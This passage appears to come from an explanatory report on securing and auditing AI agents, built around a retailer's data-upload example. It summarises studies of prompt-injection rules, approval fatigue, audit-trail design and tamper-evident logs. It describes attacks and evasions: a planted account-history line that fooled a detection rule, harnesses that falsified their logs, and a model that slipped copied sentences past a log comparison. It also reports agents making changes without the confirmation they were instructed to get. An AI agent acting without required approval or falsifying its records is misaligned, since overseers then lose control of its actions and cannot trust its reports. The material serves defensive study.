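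Kekatos and colleagues got better results with a more specific rule, which flagged only payments to recipients absent from earlier account data. Flags on harmless banking runs fell from 44% to 24%, while detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. But an attacker can tamper with the history that such a rule relies on. A single planted line, formatted like an account entry, made the attacker look like a known recipient in 94% of the runs that the rule had flagged. The researchers prevented this by trusting a name only if it came from a lookup the agent had made. The retailer's harness should likewise take the partner's address from its own directory, not from a customer's note.

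### Guarantees and their price

Supporters of fixed rules want protection that doesn't depend on a classifier recognising an attack. Costa and colleagues argue that banks, hospitals and large companies need deterministic guarantees, because a detector that usually works can still fail against a determined attacker. The tests on Sapien support this argument, since most attacks remained impossible even when the attacker fully controlled the agent. However, the guarantee covers only what is written in the rule. With Sapien, it also depends on a model translating the user's wishes correctly, though the model usually does this before an attacker can reach it.

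A more practical objection is that someone has to classify every tool, label every data source and keep both up to date. Kekatos and colleagues sorted tools by keywords in their names and got 47 of 54 exactly right. In an early version, the pattern "ack", meant to find approvals, also matched unrelated Slack tools. Many organisations skip this work and write their rules into the agent's instructions instead. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of such instruction files in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness, so they worked only if the model followed them.

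Rules also miss harms that the people who wrote them did not foresee. In another collection that Kekatos and colleagues tested, 136 of 483 attacks ended in an action outside all five categories, such as changing a spam filter. In a third collection, where much of the harm lay in what the agent wrote, the rules flagged 23.6% of unsafe records and 16.3% of safe ones, little better than guessing. A model that reads the conversation has a better chance of catching such cases.

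For the retailer, the benefits of a fixed rule on customer data outweigh the drawbacks, because the agent has few legitimate reasons to send records outside, and the company can list the permitted recipients. A general assistant that handles a different task every hour is much harder to confine this way.

### Approval by habit

Letting a person approve exceptions makes a strict rule workable, but the rule then protects only as well as that person checks. If an approver examines a share *a* of requests and recognises a harmful one with probability *r* when examining it, the approval step stops a share *a* · *r* of harmful requests. Someone who examines one request in five and recognises 90% of the harmful ones among them stops only 18% of all harmful requests. If receiving fewer approval requests leads the same person to examine four in five, the share rises to 72%.

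Costa and colleagues warn of "confirmation fatigue" but do not measure it. The best evidence for it is Anthropic's finding that users paid less attention to permission prompts as they saw more of them, which suggests that people approve out of habit. Users also approved 93% of prompts, but that proves little by itself because most requests are probably harmless. Neither finding shows how many harmful requests people approve. An operator could measure this by mixing harmless imitations of harmful requests in with the real requests and counting how many of the imitations people approve.

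A history-based rule can reduce prompts to the user by triggering one only when the agent tries to send data after reading sensitive data. Sapien reduces prompts further by returning a blocked call to the agent, which can try a permitted route without involving the user.

An agent may also act without asking. Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents that are instructed to get the user's confirmation before changing anything. The agent made a change in 88.7% of runs, but the researchers found explicit permission beforehand in only 52.5% of all runs. So in about four in ten of the runs with a change, the agent either acted without permission or received it in words that the researchers' search missed. A harness that enforces the rule would have blocked the change until it had a recorded approval.

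The approval has to be specific. Kekatos and colleagues propose tying it to the exact recipient and amount, so that permission for one payment cannot cover another. At the retailer, the approver should see the file and its destination, and should not be the employee who asked for the transfer. The harness also has to count how often the agent uses each approval. Shah and Kathrotia describe how an agent that retries a task or resumes after a crash can carry out one approved action several times. They recommend keeping the count outside the conversation, where a restart cannot erase it.

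## What an audit trail has to record

Suppose a customer complains, three months after the retailer's upload, that the delivery partner has her home address. An investigator who wasn't there has to rely on what the retailer's systems recorded at the time to find out which file left the company, who ordered the transfer and whether a manager approved it.

### Debugging logs, transcripts and audit trails

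A debugging log helps developers find faults and typically contains error messages and response times. For the upload, it might hold only the line "upload_file: success, 840 ms". A transcript contains the text that the user, the model and the tools exchanged, so it would include the employee's instruction, the upload call and the returned link.

An audit trail is for people who have to judge conduct afterwards. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines it as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical events to the decisions behind them, such as who approved a change and on what conditions. The paper observes that developers' tracking tools often omit these decisions, which may survive only in email threads. Its design covers a language model from training to deployment rather than an agent's run, but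 agents' runs also involve approvals.

A transcript can look complete and still leave out a lot. It doesn't normally include the exact model version, each tool's permissions or the rules in force that day. If a gateway blocks a call and returns only a general error, the transcript doesn't show that a rule was involved, let alone which one. When a harness undoes a failed attempt and tries again, it may remove the failed turns from the history, even though undoing the attempt doesn't recall any email the agent sent during it.

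Text removed from a request can still influence the model. Model servers often store intermediate results so that they don't have to process earlier text again. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of seven families of open models in which stored results from an abandoned attempt changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the requests no longer contained the abandoned text. They expect the problem mainly on servers that keep stored results throughout a session.

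A harness may archive every message without recording which ones the model still received after compaction replaced earlier messages with a summary. If the employee began by forbidding the agent to share home addresses, the archive contains that rule even if the summary left it out. To tell whether the model still had the rule when it acted, an investigator needs a record of what each compaction kept and dropped.

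A tool's reply is only a report of what happened in another system. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which agents recovered least well when tools returned plausible but corrupted data without an error code. The transcript of such a run would look like the transcript of a successful run.

### One entry, field by field

The table shows an entry that the retailer's harness might write for the upload. In this version of the run, the harness blocked the agent's first attempt because the agent had read customer records. A manager then approved the transfer, and the agent tried again. All the values are invented.

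| Field | Entry | What an investigator could not establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2 October 2026, requested 14:12:08 UTC, completed 14:12:11 | Whether the approval came before the upload |
| Session | S-4471 | Which other calls belong to the run |
| Parent step | Model reply 4, which repeated the call that the harness had blocked after reply 3 | That this was a second attempt |
| Agent and model version | Support agent 3.2, exact model release, fingerprint of the standing instructions and tool list | Which software and settings produced the call |
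| Person represented | Employee E-118 | Whose authority the agent was using |
| Credential | Token T-902, valid for ten minutes, uploads to partner storage only | What the agent had permission to do |
| Arguments | File "late-orders.csv" with its fingerprint, partner folder "deliveries" | Which data left and where it went |
| Result | Accepted, receipt R-5531 from the storage service | Whether the service took the file |
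| Policy decision | Allowed under version 6 of the customer-data rule | Which rule the harness applied |
| Approval | A-77 from manager M-12 at 14:11:40, for this file and folder, used once | Who agreed, and to what |

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short value that software computes from a file's contents. If someone later replaces the file with a different file of the same name, the fingerprints no longer match. The credential field holds the token's number but not the token itself, because anyone who could read the log might use the token. The blocked attempt, the approval and each compaction have their own entries.

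The harness should write these entries itself, because the model may misreport what it read or did. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asks how agents could log their actions and intent verifiably. A harness can observe the actions, but for intent it can only store the model's stated reasons, which may be inaccurate.

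Shah and Kathrotia built software that writes similar records for tool calls and seven other types of event, including compactions, rollbacks and handovers to sub-agents. The records averaged 524 bytes, and producing one took a median of 12.5 to 81.6 microseconds, depending on the type of event. A run that produces a thousand records would take up about half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day would produce about half a terabyte. The software keeps the full text of messages in a separate store with restricted access and puts only pointers and fingerprints in the records. Much of the expense that Srikumar and Nguyen expect from full logging would therefore probably come from the text, not from the records.

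### Five conditions for an audit

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, start from the verdict that an auditor wants to reach and work back to the evidence it requires. They write the verdict as

*V* = (*s*, *c*, ν, *r*, σ),

where *s* is the action, *c* its context, ν the finding that it complied with a policy or violated it, *r* the responsible party or chain of parties, and σ the protection of the record against tampering. Each part depends on a different condition.

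| Condition | Auditor's question | How the retailer's record could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | What happened? | It lists the database query but not which customers' records came back |
| Coverage of the run | In what context? | It omits the blocked first attempt |
| Checkable policy | Did the action comply? | It doesn't name the approver |
| Attribution | Who was responsible? | It names the sub-agent that uploaded the file but not the employee |
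| Integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | An administrator can change an entry without leaving a trace |

For recoverable actions, Nian and colleagues measure both coverage, which is how many of the relevant actions appear in the record, and fidelity, which is how much of each one survives. Suppose an investigator needs four fields to reconstruct a call, and the retailer's log keeps two of them for each of the four calls. The log then has 100% coverage but only 50% fidelity. A company that reported only the coverage would make its log seem much more complete than it is.

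They also measure the record's coverage of the run by the share of phases it includes and by the amount of activity in the missing phases. A record with 90% of the phases might lack one step or a thousand. If the retailer's record contains no approval phase, either nobody asked for approval or nobody recorded the request. Explicit markers at the start and end of each phase could remove this ambiguity, but Nian and colleagues treat the problem as unsolved.

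The other four conditions depend on integrity, because a complete record is of little use if someone could have rewritten it. Techniques such as linking entries by their hashes make changes detectable.

The framework is more useful as a checklist than as a proven standard. Nian and colleagues argue informally that the five conditions are enough, and they accept that robots, for example, might require others. They haven't fully audited a deployed system, and they give no guidance on how high each measurement should be.

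### One missing field

A policy check on a record can have three outcomes: the run complied, it violated the policy, or the record doesn't contain enough to decide. Let *F* be the set of fields that a rule requires, and *R*(*s*) the fields that the record contains about step *s*. Nian and colleagues count the rule as decidable only if

*F* ⊆ ⋃ *R*(*s*), taken over all steps *s* that bear on the rule.

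If even one required field is missing from all of these steps, the condition fails and the rule is undecidable, no matter how many events are logged.

Suppose that when an employee of the retailer orders a transfer of customer records, someone else must approve it before the upload. An investigator needs to know what kind of data the file held, who ordered the transfer, who approved it, and when the approval and the upload happened. If the log stores "approved: yes" without a name, the investigator can't rule out that the employee approved their own transfer. Logging more entries in this format would not help. Adding the approver's name to the format solves the problem for future runs, but for past runs the investigator can recover the name only if another system, such as the manager's email, still holds it.

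Nian and colleagues call this "not a deep result", since it follows almost directly from their definition. The definition is slightly too strict for some violations, because an entry with "approved: no" would prove a breach without anyone's name. But without the name, the retailer cannot prove that it complied or catch an employee who approved their own request, which is what the rule is meant to prevent.

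A company can look for such gaps before it deploys an agent by comparing the fields that each rule requires with the log format. If two of the retailer's five rules depend on the approver's name, the retailer can check only 60% of its rules from a log that omits the name. This works for rules that software can check mechanically. Nian and colleagues leave for future research the rules that depend on meaning, such as one about whether an email discloses enough to identify a customer.

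Recorded runs often lack the fields an ordinary rule needs. Shah and Kathrotia note that the runs Kekatos and colleagues used for their tests rarely included approvals and never included timestamps.

### Reconstructing a run without its log

An investigator cannot rely on running the agent again to replace a missing record. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that an AI system may produce different outputs under similar conditions, so an incident may not recur. Participants at the May 2026 NIST workshop it describes also identified gaps in how organisations collect evidence.

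Nian and colleagues report tests of a method that recovers part of what happened in a run from the agents' final text. While each agent writes, the system slightly shifts the agent's word choices in a pattern that depends on a secret key. An auditor with the key can later divide the text into segments and estimate which agent wrote each one, even if the names and the boundaries between turns are gone.

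In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned between 81.8% and 86.7% of the tokens to the right agent. It also recovered the order of the segments well, with similarity scores of 0.91 to 0.95. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, its attribution score was only 21.5% to 24.5%, while the comparison methods scored at most 4.2%. Picking one of four to six agents at random would be right 17% to 25% of the time. If the score is a simple share of correct answers, the method did little better than guessing, but the other methods scored well below chance, which suggests that the measure was stricter.

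The method has to be in place before the run, and it recovers only authorship and order. At the retailer, it might show which sub-agent wrote the email to the partner, but not whether the manager approved the upload, because the email's wording holds no trace of that. Nian and colleagues say that it cannot check policies or repair a record that someone has altered. They tested it only on accidental damage, not against an attacker who tries to remove the signal.

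### Linking calls across services

The retailer's run leaves records in the harness, the gateway, the database and the partner's storage. A trace identifier can connect them. It is a long random number that the harness creates at the start of a run and sends with every request. Each service logs this number with a number for its own step and the number of the step that called it. An investigator can then collect all records with the same trace identifier and arrange them as a tree.

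The chain breaks if a service ignores the identifier. If the partner's storage doesn't record it, the retailer has to match the upload by its receipt, fingerprint or time. A trace identifier also doesn't prove who made a call, because any program that receives it can copy it into its own requests.

OpenTelemetry calls the record of one operation a span and is developing common names for what goes into it. According to its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a span for a model call covers a request that produces either a reply or a tool call, and the span's name combines the operation and the model. The software vendor TrueFoundry says a span also includes token counts, durations and outcomes. It says the conventions also cover passing trace information through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools.

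These conventions were designed to be flexible, and their defaults suit monitoring better than auditing. According to the database vendor Greptime (2026), a developer can start recording calls to OpenAI's models with one line of code, but has to turn on the recording of prompts and replies separately. Leaving it off protects private data and saves storage, but a company that keeps this default will know that the model ran and for how long, but not what the employee asked for.

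OpenTelemetry's conventions still have the status "Development", so field names may change. OpenTelemetry tells the makers of existing recording software not to switch to a newer version by default, so that updates don't break their users' systems. Two services in the same run may therefore use different names for the same field, and an investigator needs to know which version each one followed.

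Shah and Kathrotia tested how much the choice of fields matters. They simulated 240 runs and inserted faults into half of them, such as a hidden instruction, a user's constraint lost in compaction, or an approval the agent used twice. They looked for the faults in three kinds of record.

| Record | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty runs traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
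| OpenTelemetry spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Shah and Kathrotia's full records | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The spans produced so many false alarms because they lacked lasting records of approval, so permitted actions looked like violations. When the researchers removed the links that show where each piece of text came from, the share of faults traced to the right step dropped from 98.3% to 48.3%. Without the data on approvals and stored server results, the share dropped to 65.0%.

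The comparison favours their design because they inserted the kinds of fault that their records are meant to reveal. It is good evidence that an audit trail should record approvals and the origin of data, but the near-perfect score is a poor guide to how often an investigator would find the cause of a real failure.

### Delegation tokens and agent identifiers

A program usually proves its permissions to another service with an access token, a piece of data that an identity service issues and that expires after a set time. A delegation token names both the agent and its principal, the person or organisation whose authority the agent uses. The retailer could handle the upload in four steps:

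1. The employee signs in, and the agent proves its own identity to the retailer's identity service.
2. The service issues a signed token that names them both, permits uploads to the partner's storage and expires after ten minutes.
3. The harness presents the token with the upload.
4. The storage service checks the signature and the permission, then records both names beside the file.

If a sub-agent makes the upload, the token must also identify the sub-agent, or the record will stop at the agent that launched it. NIST has discussed several existing and emerging standards for this kind of problem. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese account of a NIST post from August 2026, mentions one of them, Transaction Tokens, which carry details of an authorisation along a chain of calls.

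A token records what an agent was allowed to do, which may differ from what it did. Nian and colleagues point out that an earlier proposal for delegation tokens covers the moment of authorisation but not the rest of the run. The sample entry therefore contains the token's number as well as the arguments and the result. Someone could also steal a token and use it in the agent's name. NIST (2026) published final guidelines in September on protecting tokens from misuse.

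To identify the agent itself, Booth and colleagues are considering SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities, and SCIM, a standard for creating and withdrawing identities across systems. They leave open whether an agent should have a fixed identity or a new one for each task. A fixed identity makes it easy to find everything the support agent has done, while a new one for each task makes it easy to tell its runs apart. The retailer can record both. It also has to record the agent's version, because an agent with the same name may behave differently after its model changes.

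An identifier doesn't have to reveal the owner to everyone who sees it. Shah and Kathrotia cite a design for China's national agent-identity system in which two public agencies each hold part of the link between an agent and its verified owner. To identify the owner, an investigator would need to compel each agency separately to disclose its part.

### What a shared account destroys

Many companies let several programs sign in to a service with the same account. Suppose all of the retailer's agents use one account for the partner's storage, and 30 uploads, including the disputed one, arrive in the same minute. The storage log then contains 30 entries under the same name. The harness's log may still show which agent and employee were behind the upload, but the storage log can't independently confirm it. If the harness's log is missing or someone has changed it, the investigator may be unable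 to tell which of the 30 entries records the disputed upload.

A shared account also weakens the retailer's control over the agents while they are running. The account must have every permission that any of the agents needs, and the retailer can't revoke one agent's access without stopping the others.

If an agent instead uses the employee's personal login, the storage log names the employee, who may never have seen the upload. If the employee says the agent did it, the log can't show whether that is true, because an upload made by hand would leave the same entry. @IT reports that NIST regards this as a legal and privacy problem as well as a security risk, particularly for financial transactions and medical data. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* notes that shared or borrowed credentials can make it impossible to tell what acted, for whom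 and with what authority.

Even an approval under the right name may prove less than it seems to. According to @IT, NIST warns that approval by habit can also weaken non-repudiation, the assurance that people cannot credibly deny what they did. The entry for the retailer's upload proves only that someone used manager M-12's account to approve it. If the harness also stored what the approval screen displayed, an investigator could at least check whether it mentioned customer addresses.

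### Standards work on agent identity

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence began its work on agent identity with the draft by Booth and colleagues in February 2026. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, says in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* that the draft drew around 650 emailed responses. More respondents favoured adapting existing standards than replacing them.

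The August post drew on these comments. Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* quotes the post's warning that sharing credentials, relying on static tokens and overusing human approvals would "only resurrect vulnerabilities" that identity specialists have spent decades trying to eliminate. In October, NIST published ten principles for agent identity systems. According to Biometric Update, they treat each agent as a separate identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and call for a tamper-evident record that the agent cannot alter and for access that is minimal, temporary and revocable.

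NIST acknowledges that existing standards and technology do not yet fully meet all ten principles. It plans demonstrations for companies and consumers, followed by a practice guide. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the centre's project page, still invites comments on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies now use for AI.)

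The February draft focused on agents inside an organisation and left out agents from untrusted outside sources. The retailer's own database and harness are inside its organisation, and it can already give each agent a separate identity there. At the partner's storage, the retailer depends on the partner to accept a delegation token and record both names.

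## Whether the record can be trusted

The sample entry for the retailer's upload names the employee, the file and the manager who approved the transfer. But the retailer's harness wrote that entry, and the retailer may be at fault, so the investigator also has to decide whether to believe the entry. A log can fail in three ways.

| Property | Question | How the retailer's log could fail |
|---|---|---|
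| Unaltered | Has anyone changed the log since the harness wrote it? | An administrator changes "214 customer records" to "14" |
| Complete | Does the log include every action it should? | The harness never recorded the blocked first attempt |
| True when written | Did each entry match the events at the time? | The harness recorded an approval that nobody gave |

A log that nobody has altered can still record events that never happened or omit events that did. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that financial auditors already treat these as two separate questions. Cryptography mainly helps to show that nobody has altered a log.

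### A chain of three entries

In a hash chain, software computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it. If *e*ᵢ is entry *i* and *H* is the hash function, the fingerprint is

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ).

Real hash functions take too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy rule: multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the number in the entry, and keep the last three digits. For the first entry, the previous fingerprint is 0.

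| Entry | Content | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read 214 customer records | 7 × 0 + 214 = 214 | 214 |
| 2 | Uploaded 214 customer records | 7 × 214 + 214 = 1,712 | 712 |
| 3 | Emailed 1 link | 7 × 712 + 1 = 4,985 | 985 |

Suppose an administrator wants the upload to look smaller and changes 214 to 14 in entry 2. Anyone who repeats the calculation gets 1,512, so the fingerprint should be 512, but the log contains 712. If the administrator replaces that fingerprint too, the check fails at entry 3, where 7 × 512 + 1 is 3,585, which gives a fingerprint of 585 instead of the logged 985.

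The toy rule is easy to cheat because changing 214 to 1,214 leaves the fingerprint the same. With a modern hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same fingerprint.

However, an administrator who controls the whole log doesn't need to find one. They can delete entry 2 and recompute the email entry's fingerprint as 7 × 214 + 1 = 1,499, whose last three digits are 499. The log now has two entries, with fingerprints 214 and 499, and it passes every check. Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an article about an open-source logging tool for agents, describes the same weakness, in which an operator deletes an embarrassing day and reseals the chain.

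### A count and a hash held by an outsider

To prevent this, the harness can regularly send the log's entry count and latest fingerprint to a witness outside the retailer. After the email, it would send 3 and 985. If the administrator later presents the shortened log, its count of 2 and fingerprint of 499 won't match those numbers. Adding an invented entry would restore the count but not the fingerprint. The witness never needs to see customer data.

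The witness has to be someone the administrator can't influence. Help Net Security notes that a witness the operator runs proves nothing to a customer. The numbers don't protect an entry until the witness has them. If the harness sends them on the hour, an administrator can rewrite the record of a 14:12 upload until 15:00.

Secure logs of this kind go back to Schneier and Kelsey's *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999) and their earlier paper *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, which describe how to protect the log of a computer that an attacker might take over. The computer starts with a secret key shared with a trusted machine, which it uses to authenticate the first log entry. After each entry, it replaces the key with a hash of that key and erases the old one. An attacker who takes over the computer finds only the current key and can't recover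 the earlier keys needed to forge earlier entries. The attacker can still delete entries, but the trusted machine will detect the deletion when it next receives the log.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that no method can protect entries written after an attacker takes over the computer, because the attacker then controls what it writes. The retailer's investigator has a harder problem, since the suspect may have controlled the harness from the start. An operator who secretly kept the first key could rewrite the entire log before handing it over.

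*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes that nobody can trust the party that writes the log. That party must publish a signed summary of the whole log after every event, and auditors demand proof that each new summary agrees with earlier ones. With a plain chain of hashes, proving that one event belongs to a log of 80 million events could take 800 megabytes of data. Crosby and Wallach instead arrange the hashes in a tree, combining them in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until only one remains. To check one entry, an auditor needs roughly one other hash per level, or about 27 for 80 million events, and the proof takes up 3 kilobytes.

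Crosby and Wallach write that "tamper-evidence requires auditing", and they assume at least one auditor who cannot be corrupted. Auditors must also compare what they have received. Otherwise the retailer could keep two logs, each with a valid chain, and show one to the customer and the other to a regulator. Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues (2020) found in *Think Global, Act Local* that few protocols for such comparisons existed and that none was suited to near-term deployment.

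### Entries that nobody wrote

A chain and a witness protect only the entries that reach the log, and others can be lost by accident. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) tested several processes writing to one log at the same time, and 9.66% of records silently disappeared with two writers and 31.32% with eight. If the retailer's support agent and seven sub-agents shared a log in this way, nearly a third of their actions could go missing, and a chain computed over the remaining entries would still be valid. Having a single process write all the entries, one after another, avoids this problem.

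A harness can also write a false or incomplete log. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies whether someone who was not present at a run can check the harness's record of it. The paper calls a record hearsay if the only evidence for it comes from the harness itself.

An audit examined the public source code of 16 agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept a log to which the software only added entries. One of these logs also had a checksum, but the same software computed it. The other 13 frameworks had no such log. A language model read the code and had to cite a file and line for each verdict. A second model, from another company, agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and also found no record that an outsider could check. People checked a sample of the audit's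 verdicts on other properties, but none on this one.

Dai and colleagues then added a hash chain to aider, a coding agent, and made aider falsify its record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain was valid in all 28 runs because the software computed the fingerprints from the false entries. A count and hash held by a witness would have matched too.

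SWE-agent, another coding agent, left gaps in its record even without interference. It accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, or sends an argument that SWE-agent rejects, SWE-agent refuses the reply and asks for another, but records neither the reply nor the refusal. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The refused calls never ran, so the record omits only attempts, but those still matter to an investigator. If the retailer's model had tried to upload the file to a stranger's server in a refused reply, such a log would not show it.

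Of the 365 unaltered records in the study, 33 had gaps or other faults that would mislead a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent. A reader could not tell from a record alone whether it had such a fault.

### What a careful reader notices

Dai and colleagues also tested how much readers can learn from a record. They ran five coding agents twice on each of 14 tasks, for at most seven minutes per run. Three language models then read the 140 records, along with the failing test's output from before each run and the final code changes, neither of which came from the harness.

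The models had to name the programming fault, quote the passages they relied on, and mark which had support beyond the agent's own words. A fixed rule then determined who had written each passage. In a separate test, the researchers altered one place in each of 115 records and asked readers whether a record had been altered. People took part in some of the tests, and the table gives their majority verdicts.

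| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named the fault from the record | 91% | 74% | 81% | 11 of 14 runs |
| Named the fault from the final code alone | 17% | 14% | 3% | Not tested |
| Quotes the reader considered corroborated | 87% | 96% | 94% | Not tested |
| Quotes the rule found corroborated | 69% | 41% | 48% | Not tested |
| Altered records flagged | 49% | 85% | 49% | 37% |
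| Unaltered records flagged | 5% | 42% | 20% | 10% |

The records were clearly useful, because the models rarely found the fault without them. But all three models overestimated their evidence, by 18 to 55 percentage points. Even the rule was lenient, because it counted tool output as corroboration although the harness had recorded that output. Only 16–22% of the quotes came from material that the harness had not written. An investigator should therefore not rely on a model's own assessment of how well the log supports its conclusions.

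Claude and DeepSeek flagged about half of the altered records. Gemini flagged more of them, but it also flagged 42% of the unaltered ones. If one record in 100 were altered, only about 9% of Claude's flags and 2% of Gemini's would be correct. Clumsier alterations would be easier to spot, since these had been refined until Claude, shown both versions side by side, picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time.

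Missing entries were especially hard to detect. When asked directly whether a record was faithful, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 aider records with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek rejected more faithful records than incomplete ones. Invented sentences were easier to detect because each claimed that tests had passed, while the record contained no test output. Claude rejected all 14 of these records. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Claude repeated the invented sentence as the agent's own report every time.

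### Comparing two records

A second writer keeps its own record of the same run from outside the harness. Every harness has to contact a model and run programs on a computer, so Dai and colleagues recorded both activities. To produce what they call a ledger, a logging proxy copied every request and reply, and another process recorded each program that started and each file that changed.

If *R* is the set of items in the harness's record and *L* the set in the ledger, software can compare them in both directions:

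- *L* ∖ *R* contains what the harness left out.
- *R* ∖ *L* contains what the harness invented or changed.

The comparison needs a few rules for each log format, including exemptions for text that a harness itself may legitimately write. In the cleanest test, the researchers fixed these rules before collecting 84 new runs with GPT-5.5. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. In 15 of those records, it correctly reported missing tool calls that SWE-agent had dropped. If the runs were an independent random sample, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5%, at 95% confidence.

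An earlier test shows what may happen with an unfamiliar log format. The comparison found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records under the exemptions the researchers had named in advance. After they saw these records and added more exemptions, it flagged only one unaltered record. A company adopting the method can expect some false alarms until it adjusts the rules to its own logs.

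The researchers also gave a language model the rules and the ledger, and asked it to add an invented passage to each of 50 records without being detected. Newly written text never got through. Copying a genuine sentence from the same record worked in all 35 attempts, because the comparison checked only whether the sentence appeared in the ledger. The equivalent at the retailer would be copying a genuine approval so that it seems to cover a second upload. The researchers then changed one line so that each ledger item could match only one passage, and all 50 attempts in the next round failed. The stricter version flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness, while the earlier version had flagged none.

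A harness that falsifies what the model sees as well as its own record is harder to catch, because the false data then enters the ledger too. In 14 runs, the researchers had the harness change failing test results into passing ones before the model saw them. The record and the model traffic agreed, but both were wrong. The process that watched the computer had recorded the test program's exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded. The exit code exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result to change. Exit codes contain very little information, so they would not reveal a false customer name in an otherwise successful database query.

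The ledger needed at least 1.08 times as much storage as the records it checked, and 2.78 times as much in the form the researchers used.

### Who could be the second writer

Several parties could keep a second record of the retailer's run, but each could confirm only part of it.

| Second writer | What it could confirm | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The text that the harness sent and the model's replies | The provider keeps no copy, or the harness also uses another provider |
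| Gateway | The upload call and its arguments | The agent uses another route, or one administrator can change both logs |
| Identity service | Who approved the upload and for which file | Someone else used the manager's account |
| Partner's storage service | That the file arrived, and when | An accomplice at the partner deletes the entry |

**The model provider** is a useful witness because the retailer can't edit the provider's copies. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls in their 84 GPT-5.5 runs, and every one matched the ledger exactly. An investigator could use the same comparison to catch an operator who had rewritten both the ledger and the log. But the provider can confirm only that the model ordered the upload, and it has a stake in any dispute about whether its model misbehaved.

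The identity service and the gateway keep records closer to the action itself. Zhao illustrates their use with an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email. He narrows this to a claim an auditor can test, that every external email with an attachment in March had prior approval for its recipient and file. The agent, the server that issues approvals, and the mail gateway each write a separate log. For one email, the approval server recorded a person's consent at 10:02:11, and the gateway recorded delivery four seconds later with the same recipient and file fingerprint. For another, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, but the approval server has no matching approval.

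That second email is enough to disprove the claim if the approval server's log is complete for the period. To prove the claim, the auditor would have to match every email in the gateway's log with an approval and establish that no email could leave without passing through the gateway. If a required record is missing, Zhao leaves the claim undecided unless another email has already disproved it.

The same firm owns all three logs in this example. The identity team supplies one and the IT department another, and no outsider holds a fingerprint of the agent's log. A manager with authority over both departments might be able to have all three changed. Another log adds protection only if the people who could falsify the first can't also change the second. Suppose the retailer's dishonest employee has an accomplice at the delivery partner who deletes the storage service's entry. The gateway's log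 still contains the upload unless someone who administers the gateway also helps them.

The comparison can also fail when no one has altered a log, because an agent can send the file through a script that bypasses the gateway. The harness may record only that a script ran, in which case neither log shows the transfer. Dai and colleagues prevented this on the model side by confining each run to a network whose only exit was the logging proxy, and no other outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. The retailer would likewise need to force the agent's traffic through its gateway.

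### Anchoring a log on a blockchain

Two companies in a dispute may not agree on a witness. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose using a public blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain and that no single party can easily rewrite. Their software arranges the fingerprints of, for example, 100 events in a tree and combines the final hash *M*ₜ with the result for the previous group:

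*R*ₜ = *H*(*M*ₜ, *R*ₜ₋₁).

It then publishes the 32-byte *R*ₜ on the blockchain, a step called anchoring. The events stay private. An operator who later deletes a whole group breaks the link between the published values.

The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. A plain chain detected edits and deletions at nine positions but missed them at the tenth, the last entry, because there is no later entry to check it against. The tree detected these too. Neither method detected a second, internally consistent version of the log, but comparing it with the anchored values did every time. The test shows that the software works as designed, though ten positions in one artificial log provide little evidence about attacks on real systems.

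Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 events in groups of 100 would cost $2.30 on a network built on top of Ethereum, a public blockchain, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At one event per second, an attacker would have up to 100 seconds to change an entry before the software anchors it. Groups of 1,000 would reduce the $2.30 to about $0.23 but give the attacker up to nearly 17 minutes. These costs vary with network fees and the price of Ethereum's currency.

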